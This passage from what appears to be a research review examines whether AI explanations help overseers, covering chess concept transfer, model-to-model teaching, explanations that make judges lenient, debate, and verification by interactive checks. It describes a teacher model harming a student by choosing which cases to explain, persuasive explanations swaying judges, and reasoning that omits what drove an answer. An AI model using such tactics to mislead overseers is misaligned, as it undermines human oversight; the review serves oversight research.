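Where the old and new behaviour differed, the trained model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral stories and 63% for refusals. The training also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

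Guo and colleagues then took the models trained on hints, copied activations from one prompt's processing into another's, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. So the explanation appears to depend on some of the same computation as the answer. This is more direct evidence of privileged access than the swaps provide, but it comes from a model trained for this one kind of question.

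The result also affects how much computation it would take to train models to explain themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that developers cannot compute the correct explanations once and reuse them, because the correct explanations depend on the model's current behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that a fixed set can work if the model's behaviour stays close enough to those explanations during training. Even explanations from a similar model in another family could be good enough.

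However, an overseer who asks the question that Guo and colleagues trained on has to name the part of the prompt that might have influenced the model, and an overseer with a knowledge gap may not know what to name. The reasoning that Hase and Potts trained is more useful here because it can mention a cue that nobody asked about. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on more varied edits to prompts made models better at predicting the effect of a named change, even in new settings, but gave mixed results for open-ended explanations.

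### A predictable rule may still be a bad one

All these experiments scored predictions against the model's answers, so an observer could do well by learning a bad rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If that is true, an observer can predict every refusal and can also see that the rule is crude, because it would block a question about the Second World War and allow a request for a poison.

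Here the observer already knows which requests are dangerous and needs to learn only how the model decides, which the explanation provides. An overseer of the breast cancer predictions may also lack medical knowledge. Such an overseer could learn from the explanations how much weight the model gives to malignancy and radiation therapy, but still not know whether those weights were right.

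## Experiments on teaching a less capable recipient

An overseer has to learn some medicine to judge whether a model's predictions about breast cancer are right. Teaching experiments give a recipient explanations or worked examples and then test how well it solves problems itself. How much we can learn from these experiments about closing a knowledge gap depends on whether the recipient lacked the knowledge beforehand and whether it still has help during the test.

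### Searching AlphaZero for ideas that people lack

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually direct attempt to teach people something that only a machine knew. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. The researchers searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles.

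AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses it to explore possible lines of play. For any position, researchers can therefore compare the line that AlphaZero prefers with lines that it considered and rejected. Schut and colleagues assume that an idea behind the preferred line appears as a direction in the network's activations. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into a rejected one. The method looks for a vector v such that

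v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

so that the idea is at least as strong throughout the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. Many vectors meet these conditions, and the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Nobody has to name the idea or know in advance what to look for.

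A vector found this way could still be noise or a familiar idea. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that the network contains counterparts of many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, which favoured ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then screened the candidate vectors in two ways.

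The first screen tested whether an idea could be taught. The researchers found other positions that met the same conditions for v. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to copy the final version's choices in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This screen removed 97.6% of the candidate ideas.

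The second screen tested novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on games between people, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a candidate idea only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than those from human games did, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 1.8% of the original candidates passed both screens.

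The novelty screen is only indirect evidence that the grandmasters lacked an idea, because it compares games rather than what players know. The teachability screen also limits what the study can show about oversight. Many of the candidates it rejected may have been noise or applied to only one position, but some may have been real knowledge that an overseer might need but that is hard to teach by example.

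### What the grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster worked on three or four ideas in three stages, with four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas without AlphaZero's lines. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never named or described the ideas, so the explanation consisted entirely of worked examples.

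In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, White would have had a losing position. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

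The table shows how many puzzles each grandmaster solved, counting AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the lines | After studying the lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the participants solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, did as well as before on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small because any whole-number changes that fit their counts would have a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 ideas. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

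The grandmaster study also had no control group. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned only to expect a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions, as one of the machine students did. The machine students' results suggest this would have been useful. The student trained on examples of one idea improved more than the control student even on random positions, so some of what it learned was not specific to that idea.

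The scoring may also have missed some understanding. According to the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. The study counted AlphaZero's move as correct, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning. But an overseer who doubts an AI's judgement also needs to be able to reject its bad moves. A closer test for oversight would mix AlphaZero's moves with tempting mistakes and ask the grandmasters to tell them apart.

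Still, the result is encouraging, because some of the world's best players seem to have learned something from a machine and applied it without help. In Shen and Tamkin's experiments, by contrast, developers learned less when they used AI. The results may differ because the grandmasters had to attempt every puzzle before seeing the machine's answer.

### Explaining ten questions to a smaller model

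Controlled teaching experiments are easier to run when the student is a language model. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) used a model with 65 billion parameters to teach one with 7 billion. Both are far less capable than current models, but the experiment separates the effect of explanations from that of examples, which the chess study did not.

The task was to answer yes-or-no general-knowledge questions that require several facts. In each of five rounds, the teacher chose two questions and explained its answers, and the researchers added the questions, answers and explanations to the student's prompt. The student then answered other questions without explanations. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 61.6%. It reached 59% when the prompt contained only questions and answers, so most of the improvement came from seeing more examples. After each round,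 the explanations increased accuracy by up to 4 points. With the student's own explanations in the prompt instead, its accuracy fell as the rounds went on.

The student answered each new question without an explanation of it, but its prompt still contained the ten earlier explanations. It was less capable than its teacher, but Saha and colleagues did not establish which facts it lacked. Facts about ten general-knowledge questions would rarely help with another, so the student probably learned more about how to break such questions down than about the world. An overseer who lacked a particular fact about a case might gain little from this kind of teaching.

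Saha and colleagues also let the teacher explain the question the student was answering, without giving away the answer. With a smaller pair of models, the student's accuracy was 58% using its own reasoning and 63% when the teacher explained every question. Accuracy reached 71% when the teacher explained only the 40% of questions where it predicted the most benefit, because some of its other explanations misled the student on questions it would have answered correctly alone. But the teacher needed the correct answers to choose this well. When it relied on its own answers and explained 20% of the questions, accuracy rose by at most 2 points.

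A teacher could also use these predictions to do harm. When it started with the questions where it predicted the least benefit, explaining 60% of them lowered the student's accuracy to that of random guessing. False content did far less damage than this choice of questions. In a separate test, the researchers prompted the teacher with false explanations so that it would write misleading ones, and these lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points compared with ordinary explanations.

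This is a risk for any scheme in which the AI chooses which of its decisions to explain. An overseer who checked the explanations one at a time might notice nothing unusual, because the harm came from the selection. Having someone else choose the cases, or choosing them at random, would remove this opportunity.

### One chain of thought and several readers

Later experiments used models that reason at length before answering. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, took the chain of thought that one model wrote for a problem and gave it to other models as though it were their own. Another model first removed any statement of the final answer. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the main task, the models read a note about a patient and calculated a clinical value.

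The recipient is tested on the same problem the explanation covers, and has the explanation throughout. "Generalise" here means that an explanation works for different readers, not that it helps a reader with new cases. This still matters for oversight, because an overseer can't learn from an explanation that only its author can follow.

Two models gave the same answer to a medical problem 25% of the time on average without any reasoning, and up to 66% of the time with a shared chain of thought. Their accuracy changed much less. The table shows the percentage of medical problems solved by the smallest model, by a stronger one and by all five on average.

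| Source of the reasoning | Nemotron 1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| The model itself | 14 | 43 | 32 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26 | 43 | 39 |
| QwQ 32B | 34 | 39 | 37 |
| DAPO 32B | 31 | 39 | 38 |
| Best combination of models | 39 | 41 | 40 |

In the combinations, two models proposed each new sentence of the reasoning and a third chose the proposal it scored as least surprising. The best combination brought average accuracy to only 40%. At that accuracy, two models can both be right at most 40% of the time, so if they agree 66% of the time, they agree on a wrong answer in at least 26% of cases. Agreement among several readers of the same explanation is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is right.

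The smallest model's score rose from 14% with its own reasoning to 39% with the best combination, which shows that a weak recipient can use reasoning it could not have produced. Nobody tested the model afterwards on new patients without help, so we don't know whether it learned to do the calculations. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 43% to 24% when it received the smallest model's reasoning, so a capable recipient did not reliably reject a bad explanation.

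Pal and colleagues also trained two small models on the medical problems with reinforcement learning, and passed their reasoning to the same five readers. For one model, this raised agreement among the readers from 25% to 46% and their accuracy from 25% to 44%. For the other, agreement rose from 11% to 39% but accuracy stayed at about 30%, so training can evidently make a model's reasoning more persuasive to other models without making it more useful.

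In a survey, 15 computer science and healthcare researchers rated chains of thought from four sources. Sources whose reasoning produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and ratings correlated more strongly with this agreement than with accuracy. The evidence is weak because there were only four sources. Many participants also lacked the medical knowledge to check the reasoning, and an overseer who knows less than the AI would have the same problem.

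### Strong models that leave out useful steps

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) asked which models write reasoning that weaker models can use. They collected more than 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admissions tests. They cut correct chains off at many points and had a weak model finish the problem from each partial chain. A chain's *transfer utility* is the weak model's average accuracy across these cut-off points. It is high if the weak model can find the answer well before the strong model's reasoning ends.

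The strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but came eleventh out of 12 for transfer utility. OpenReasoning-32B answered only 58% correctly and came second. Across the models, Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, so reasoning from the more accurate models tended to be less helpful.

This relationship is uncertain. The models' overall ranks, which the paper also lists, give a correlation of only about −0.17, and with 12 models either figure could easily be due to chance. The published interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is too narrow to reflect how much the result might change with different models. Kimi-K2-Thinking is one clear exception. It came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, so a capable model can write helpful reasoning.

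GPT-OSS-120B probably ranked low partly because a strong model can skip steps that a weak one needs. Longer chains of thought generally had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68, but the ranking of models stayed fairly similar after the researchers adjusted for length. The ranking also held when they used only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appeared.

Training may do little to correct this. Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of three reward models had almost no relationship with transfer utility among problems that all 12 reasoning models had solved. Training on such scores would give a model little reward for writing out the steps that a weaker reader needs.

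The weak models in these tests received part of an explanation for the problem they were solving, so the main result again concerns generalisation across readers. But the researchers also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can check a strong one's work. They gave weak models complete chains of thought, some leading to wrong answers, and had them judge whether each answer was correct. The strong models had made some of the errors themselves, and another model had inserted the others partway through.

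In mathematics, the more useful a model's reasoning was to the weak models, the better they checked it. For one of them, Phi-3-Mini, a reasoning model's transfer utility correlated at about 0.9 with the share of Phi's error reports that were right, for both inserted and natural errors. Natural errors in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning were unusually hard to detect. On a scale where 1 means catching every error with no false alarms, Phi scored 0.83 on this model's inserted errors but only 0.47 on its natural ones. It scored 0.63 on natural errors from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

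On the science questions, the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the necessary facts. A reader can check a step in algebra by redoing it, but cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether a claim about a chemical reaction is true. So clearer reasoning seems to help an overseer who could not have found the solution but can verify each step, and to help much less when the steps depend on facts the overseer lacks, which is the harder part of the informed oversight problem.

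### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

A teacher may know all the right answers and still choose examples that mislead a particular student. Suppose a biologist teaches the difference between fish and mammals by showing a trout labelled "fish" and a whale labelled "mammal". A student who groups animals by shape will conclude that a shark is a mammal, because it looks more like the whale. Both labels were correct, but the student generalised from them differently than the teacher did. A cow would have been a better example of a mammal for this student.

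Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, studied this problem with 480 people and machine teachers. The task was to sort items arranged on a grid into categories. In some versions, the items were stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied with their position. The teacher knew the categories and revealed one labelled example of each, and the student labelled the rest. The researchers could rearrange the teacher's grid so that items close together for the teacher were far apart for the student. They call the similarity between the two arrangements *representational alignment*.

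People generally learned more from teachers whose arrangement resembled their own. A teacher with an alignment of 0.3 and no errors produced about the same results as one with an alignment of 0.8 that mislabelled 40% of the items. The researchers varied the error rates afterwards, in the analysis. The pattern was less clear when each category was a column of the grid. People did not seem to expect columns, and often used some other rule to spread the labels.

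The recipients in this experiment had no way to know the categories in advance, and they had to label items that the teacher had not explained. But the knowledge they lacked was only a set of arbitrary labels, and the teachers gave no explanations in words. A teacher that can use words could tell the recipient which features matter, for example that whales breathe air, but this would help only if the recipient understood the feature or could learn it.

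A highly capable AI may be badly aligned with people in this sense. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contributed more to its strong play. If this holds more widely, the knowledge that makes an AI better than its overseer may also be the hardest to express in the overseer's terms.

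Schut and colleagues got around this difficulty by showing grandmasters examples and relying on their skill at finding patterns. They suspect that recipients with less expertise would need other methods. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, so that the players could learn why it had rejected their plans.

An explainer could also adapt to its recipient. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated teachers that chose examples to suit how their students arranged the items. These teachers did well with a single student, but the students' average accuracy dropped quickly as the class grew, because one set of examples had to suit students who saw the items differently. A developer that wrote one explanation for every overseer, whether doctors, engineers or smaller models, could face the same problem.

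## Experiments on judging answers with an explanation in hand

In teaching experiments, recipients use what they have learned to answer questions themselves. An overseer more often has to approve or reject an answer the AI has already given, with the AI's explanation beside it. A misleading explanation can also cause the overseer to misjudge other cases. Suppose a diagnostic model mistakes the shadow of a blood vessel for a fracture and gives a convincing explanation. A trainee who accepts it misdiagnoses the patient and may later read similar shadows as fractures. Saunders's scheme carries the same risk, because the overseer uses past explanations to judge later actions.

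### Explanations that make judges more lenient

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that accept images as well as text. Each model saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation given for the answer. It could be a plain explanation, which justified the answer in ordinary prose, a chain of thought, which was the reasoning written along with the answer, or a persuasive explanation, which rewrote that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, such as compliments or threats.

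The table shows two measures, averaged over the 14 judges. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so a fall means that the judge accepts more wrong answers. The incorrect rejection rate is the share of correct answers that a judge rejects.

| Explanation | Correct rejection rate | Incorrect rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
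| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers less often when they saw explanations. The rejection rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with plain explanations and by 12.5 with deliberately persuasive ones, so the persuasive explanations were no more misleading on average. Judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and reporting accuracy alone would have obscured most of the decline in rejecting wrong answers.

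To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling answers apart or just more willing to accept them, Cai and colleagues calculated

discriminability = z(correct rejection rate) − z(incorrect rejection rate)

criterion = ½ [z(correct rejection rate) + z(incorrect rejection rate)],

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A lower criterion means that the judge accepts answers more readily. Explanations lowered the average criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 and had no clear effect on average discriminability. The judges became more lenient without learning anything that helped them separate right answers from wrong ones.

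The judges were swayed by text that supported the proposed answer, not simply by the presence of extra text. Vague explanations with no content specific to the question made them slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made all 14 much stricter. After seeing a supporting explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

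The effect varied between judges. When judges saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points on average for the eight open models and by about 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers, although Luna became more lenient on a separate set of images. The researchers ran the commercial models at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may overstate how easily these models are misled when they reason at length. In a separate test, asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

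Changing the model that wrote the explanations made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the original ones, and when Gemini 3 Flash wrote plain explanations instead, the fall was 12.4 points. The effect also appeared in every image domain. With plain explanations, rejection of wrong answers fell by 8.2 points for charts, 9.4 for medical images, and 20.9 for questions that tend to make models report things that aren't in the picture.

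On the separate set, which asked about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, judges rejected 50.3%. The box marked a real object, but not the one that answered the question. Pointing to evidence can therefore mislead judges even when they can inspect it themselves.

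Knowing the subject only partly protected judges from persuasive explanations. Cai and colleagues also used easy questions, 93.2% of which the judges answered correctly by themselves. Persuasive explanations still lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from about 84% to 77%. Telling judges to be conservative, or to work out their own answer first, helped on average but not for every model. All of these judges could see the image that settled the question. An overseer who knew less than the AI would have less to check a plausible explanation against.

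### One advisor or two opponents

A judge might resist a misleading explanation better if a second model argued for the opposite answer, as in debate. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

In some early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy in this setting. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

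The hidden text created a knowledge gap, but debaters could narrow it by quoting the text. A lone advisor assigned the wrong answer has no reason to quote the passage that refutes it, whereas an opponent in a debate does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) attributes many of the errors that people made in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to the advisor obscuring the relevant evidence. These experiments assigned the advisor a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the advisor would have been right half the time.

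Carro and colleagues ran debates without a hidden text. Their 507 human judges were not experts in the ten scientific and technological developments debated, and the debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Each chose between two statements, read a debate, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advisor instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

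The advantage for debate is less clear than these changes suggest. The judges who read debates started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. They finished about 9 percentage points above the judges who had an advisor. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a gap this size between groups that small could be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements would also be poor protection against a capable AI arguing for something false.

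Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell with debate from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Testing judges on a question nobody debated

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate helped judges answer a question it had not covered. They believe no earlier debate experiment had tested this. In one example, a judge may start out believing that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The judge reads a debate about whether United States policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for such aircraft or only supported research. The final question is whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who has learned from the debate that the aircraft were in service should choose the commercial flight.

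Accuracy went from 50.56% before the debate to 58.43% on the new question afterwards. The percentages are consistent with 45 and 52 correct answers among 89 people. Carro and colleagues describe this as a benefit that transfers to related subtopics, but their test gives p = 1.0, which is no evidence of an effect. The questions after the debate also differed from those before it and may have been easier.

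Even a clear gain would have shown only a narrow kind of teaching, because the researchers chose the questions so that one general fact about each topic pointed to the correct answer to every question on it. This design could also spread an error from one question to the rest. If the wrong side convinced a judge that the aircraft never flew commercially, the judge would probably answer the other questions about them incorrectly too.

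### When a critic helps

Carro and colleagues assigned models the statements they had to defend, but in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models argued for what they believed. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the consultancy version, it defended its solution to a weaker judge. In the debate version, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution, so it lacked ability rather than information.

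The experiment covered five pairs of strong and weak models. For three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, which the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 points less often. Without a critic, the strong model's defence made the judge more likely to accept its answer, whether or not the answer was right. So an advisor can do harm without any intent to deceive, by defending its own mistaken answer.

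For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. For example, a useful critic might supply an input that makes a program fail, which the judge can trace through the code. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, judges checked less when they had a critic and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability.

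A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. This suggests the judge gained from having something specific to check rather than from hearing a longer argument.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a mathematical model of a judge who cannot solve the task at all and so picks between two opposing answers at random, which makes debate useless. The paper proves that such a judge does better if the two advisors first try to resolve their disagreement together, provided both are reasonably calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. If they usually agree, accuracy depends very little on the judge. But the overseer must then trust the advisors, and an overseer who suspects that they share a reason to mislead cannot assume that their confidence is honest.

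### People who decide with AI advice

Some explanations improve people's decisions by making them follow the advice more often. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI combined several types of input to advise people on decisions. People who saw only the overall recommendation followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice 61.8% of the time. The rate was 63.9% with an added explanation, 63.1% with added separate advice from each type of input, and 66.9% with both.

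People in the better-performing groups followed the AI more often but were no better at telling its correct advice from its mistakes. Across the trial, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If the four groups were about equal in size, these figures imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, and that someone who always followed it would have done better than any of the groups. Relying on the AI more helped here because its advice was usually right, but would do harm in cases where it was usually wrong.

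Similarly, the judges in Cai and colleagues' study accepted more answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people check facts more efficiently but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

Professional knowledge does not necessarily prevent people from over-trusting explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes an experiment in which 11 AI professionals at Microsoft used charts meant to explain a model. The charts sometimes helped them find missing data, but more often the professionals over-trusted or misread them. They remained overconfident even when the researchers had altered the charts so that the explanations made no sense, and some of them made up stories to account for the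 oddities.

Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that AI assistance improves people's decisions only when it makes the recommendation easier to verify. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to verify, because checking the rows, columns and boxes takes much less work than solving the puzzle. Highlighting the numbers that most influenced the solver would not help, since the reader would still have to solve the puzzle to know whether the answer was right. On this view, the apartment buyers' price formula failed to help with the odd apartments because it explained the model's estimate without letting people check it.

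People also have to do the checking. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Cognitive forcing is interface design that makes people think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the advice.

### Checking a claim without understanding the model

Zhang and colleagues extend the argument for verification by showing that a person can sometimes decide whether to accept an AI's claim without knowing how the AI reached it or assuming that the AI is honest. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

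The reviewer asks for details, runs a series of checks, and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. A review has two error rates, the chance of accepting a false claim and the chance of rejecting a true one. More checks reduce the first rate but increase the second, because each check is another opportunity for the AI to answer badly or for the reviewer to make a mistake.

Let q be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, and c the least chance that the reviewer does so. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

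1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this figure across all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. A true claim passes each check with probability at least a × c, where a is the lowest probability that the AI gives an adequate answer.

In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, an AI claims that C is the product of two large matrices (grids of numbers), A and B. Multiplying A and B to check this takes a lot of arithmetic. Rusins Freivalds's 1977 shortcut is to pick a random list t of zeros and ones, multiply B by t and then A by the result, and compare this with C multiplied by t. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is ½. The example assumes that the reviewer and the AI each perform correctly about 99% of the time. After five checks, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3%, and the chance of rejecting a right one is at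 most 8.9%.

Those figures meet the targets they set, which were 5% for accepting false claims and 10% for rejecting true ones. With four checks, the upper bound on false acceptance would be 6.5%, and with six, the upper bound on false rejection would exceed 10%. In the same example, they assume that a person who multiplies the matrices in full has a 6.2% chance of making a mistake, so the small random checks give a better guarantee than the full multiplication.

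The method works much less well when each check covers little of the claim. Suppose an AI says that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but it fails one of the organiser's 100 requirements. A random check may have only a 1% chance of testing that requirement. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. If the organiser spends four fifths of the checks on questions suggested by the conversation, which are not guaranteed to help find the failure, it takes 1,663. If every mistake in checking led to a rejection, a good schedule would almost certainly be rejected. Going through the 100 requirements once would be far more sensible.

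The guarantee depends on c holding even when the AI presents its answers in a way meant to confuse the reviewer, and nobody has measured whether it does. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments with people. They report conversations in which one model questioned another, but the questioner chose its own challenges rather than running checks with known error rates.

Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way about graduate-level science. In conversations where Sonnet never changed its answer, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder set of exam questions, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge or tools to check the harder claims. If so, questioning the AI stopped helping when the knowledge gap was larger.

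### Whether checks could replace explanations that generalise

Unlike any explanation in this section, a good check offers a guarantee against accepting false claims that holds whatever the AI writes. It can also generalise. Freivalds's test works for every matrix product, so someone who learns it can check any product for errors, including products that nobody has explained.

But the test relies on a proof that every wrong product fails it at least half the time. Most decisions an overseer has to judge have no such proof. In the plagiarism example, if a random set of books exposes a copy one time in a thousand, the overseer would need about 3,000 sets to reduce the chance of missing a copy to 5%. The overseer has no test at all for messages encrypted in the random bits of a cat picture.

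An overseer also needs to know what to check. The conference organiser can list every requirement because rooms and speakers are familiar. Someone reviewing a design for a particle accelerator would leave out any danger that only the AI knew about, so the design could pass every check and still be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover the formalised version of a claim, which may not be the claim that matters. They also exclude contested judgements and claims about how a program behaves on every input.

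People may still be unable to judge the steps of an argument after it has been divided up for them. In a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Roytburg and colleagues' weak models had a related difficulty with science questions, where following the reasoning did not give them the facts they lacked.

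Reviewers also have to repeat the checks for every decision. If each matrix product needs five checks, a thousand products need 5,000, and one product passing is no evidence that the next is correct. This is manageable if software can run the checks, but not if each one needs an expert.

Explanations could fill some of the gaps in the checks. If an AI explained how a certain magnet arrangement could fail, the overseer could add that failure to the list and test every later design for it. The explanation would then serve the purpose Saunders wanted, and the overseer would not have to trust the AI's word that a particular design is safe.

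## Experiments on explanations read from a model's internal activity

An AI's explanation may leave out the fact an overseer most needs, even when the AI writes out its reasoning before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues found an example in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A user asked it to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the cartoon's popularity. The cartoon was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

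Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the researchers gave the character an invented name, the model made him peace-seeking in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson seems to have overridden the request, but an overseer reading the reasoning in those 27 responses would find no false statement about this.

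Whatever influenced these answers passed through the model's activations, so an overseer might learn more by reading the activations. Researchers have tested three tools for this: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs).

### How the tools turn activations into words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, which several of these experiments use, the list has 3,584 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to represent more concepts than the list has numbers, so the concepts overlap.

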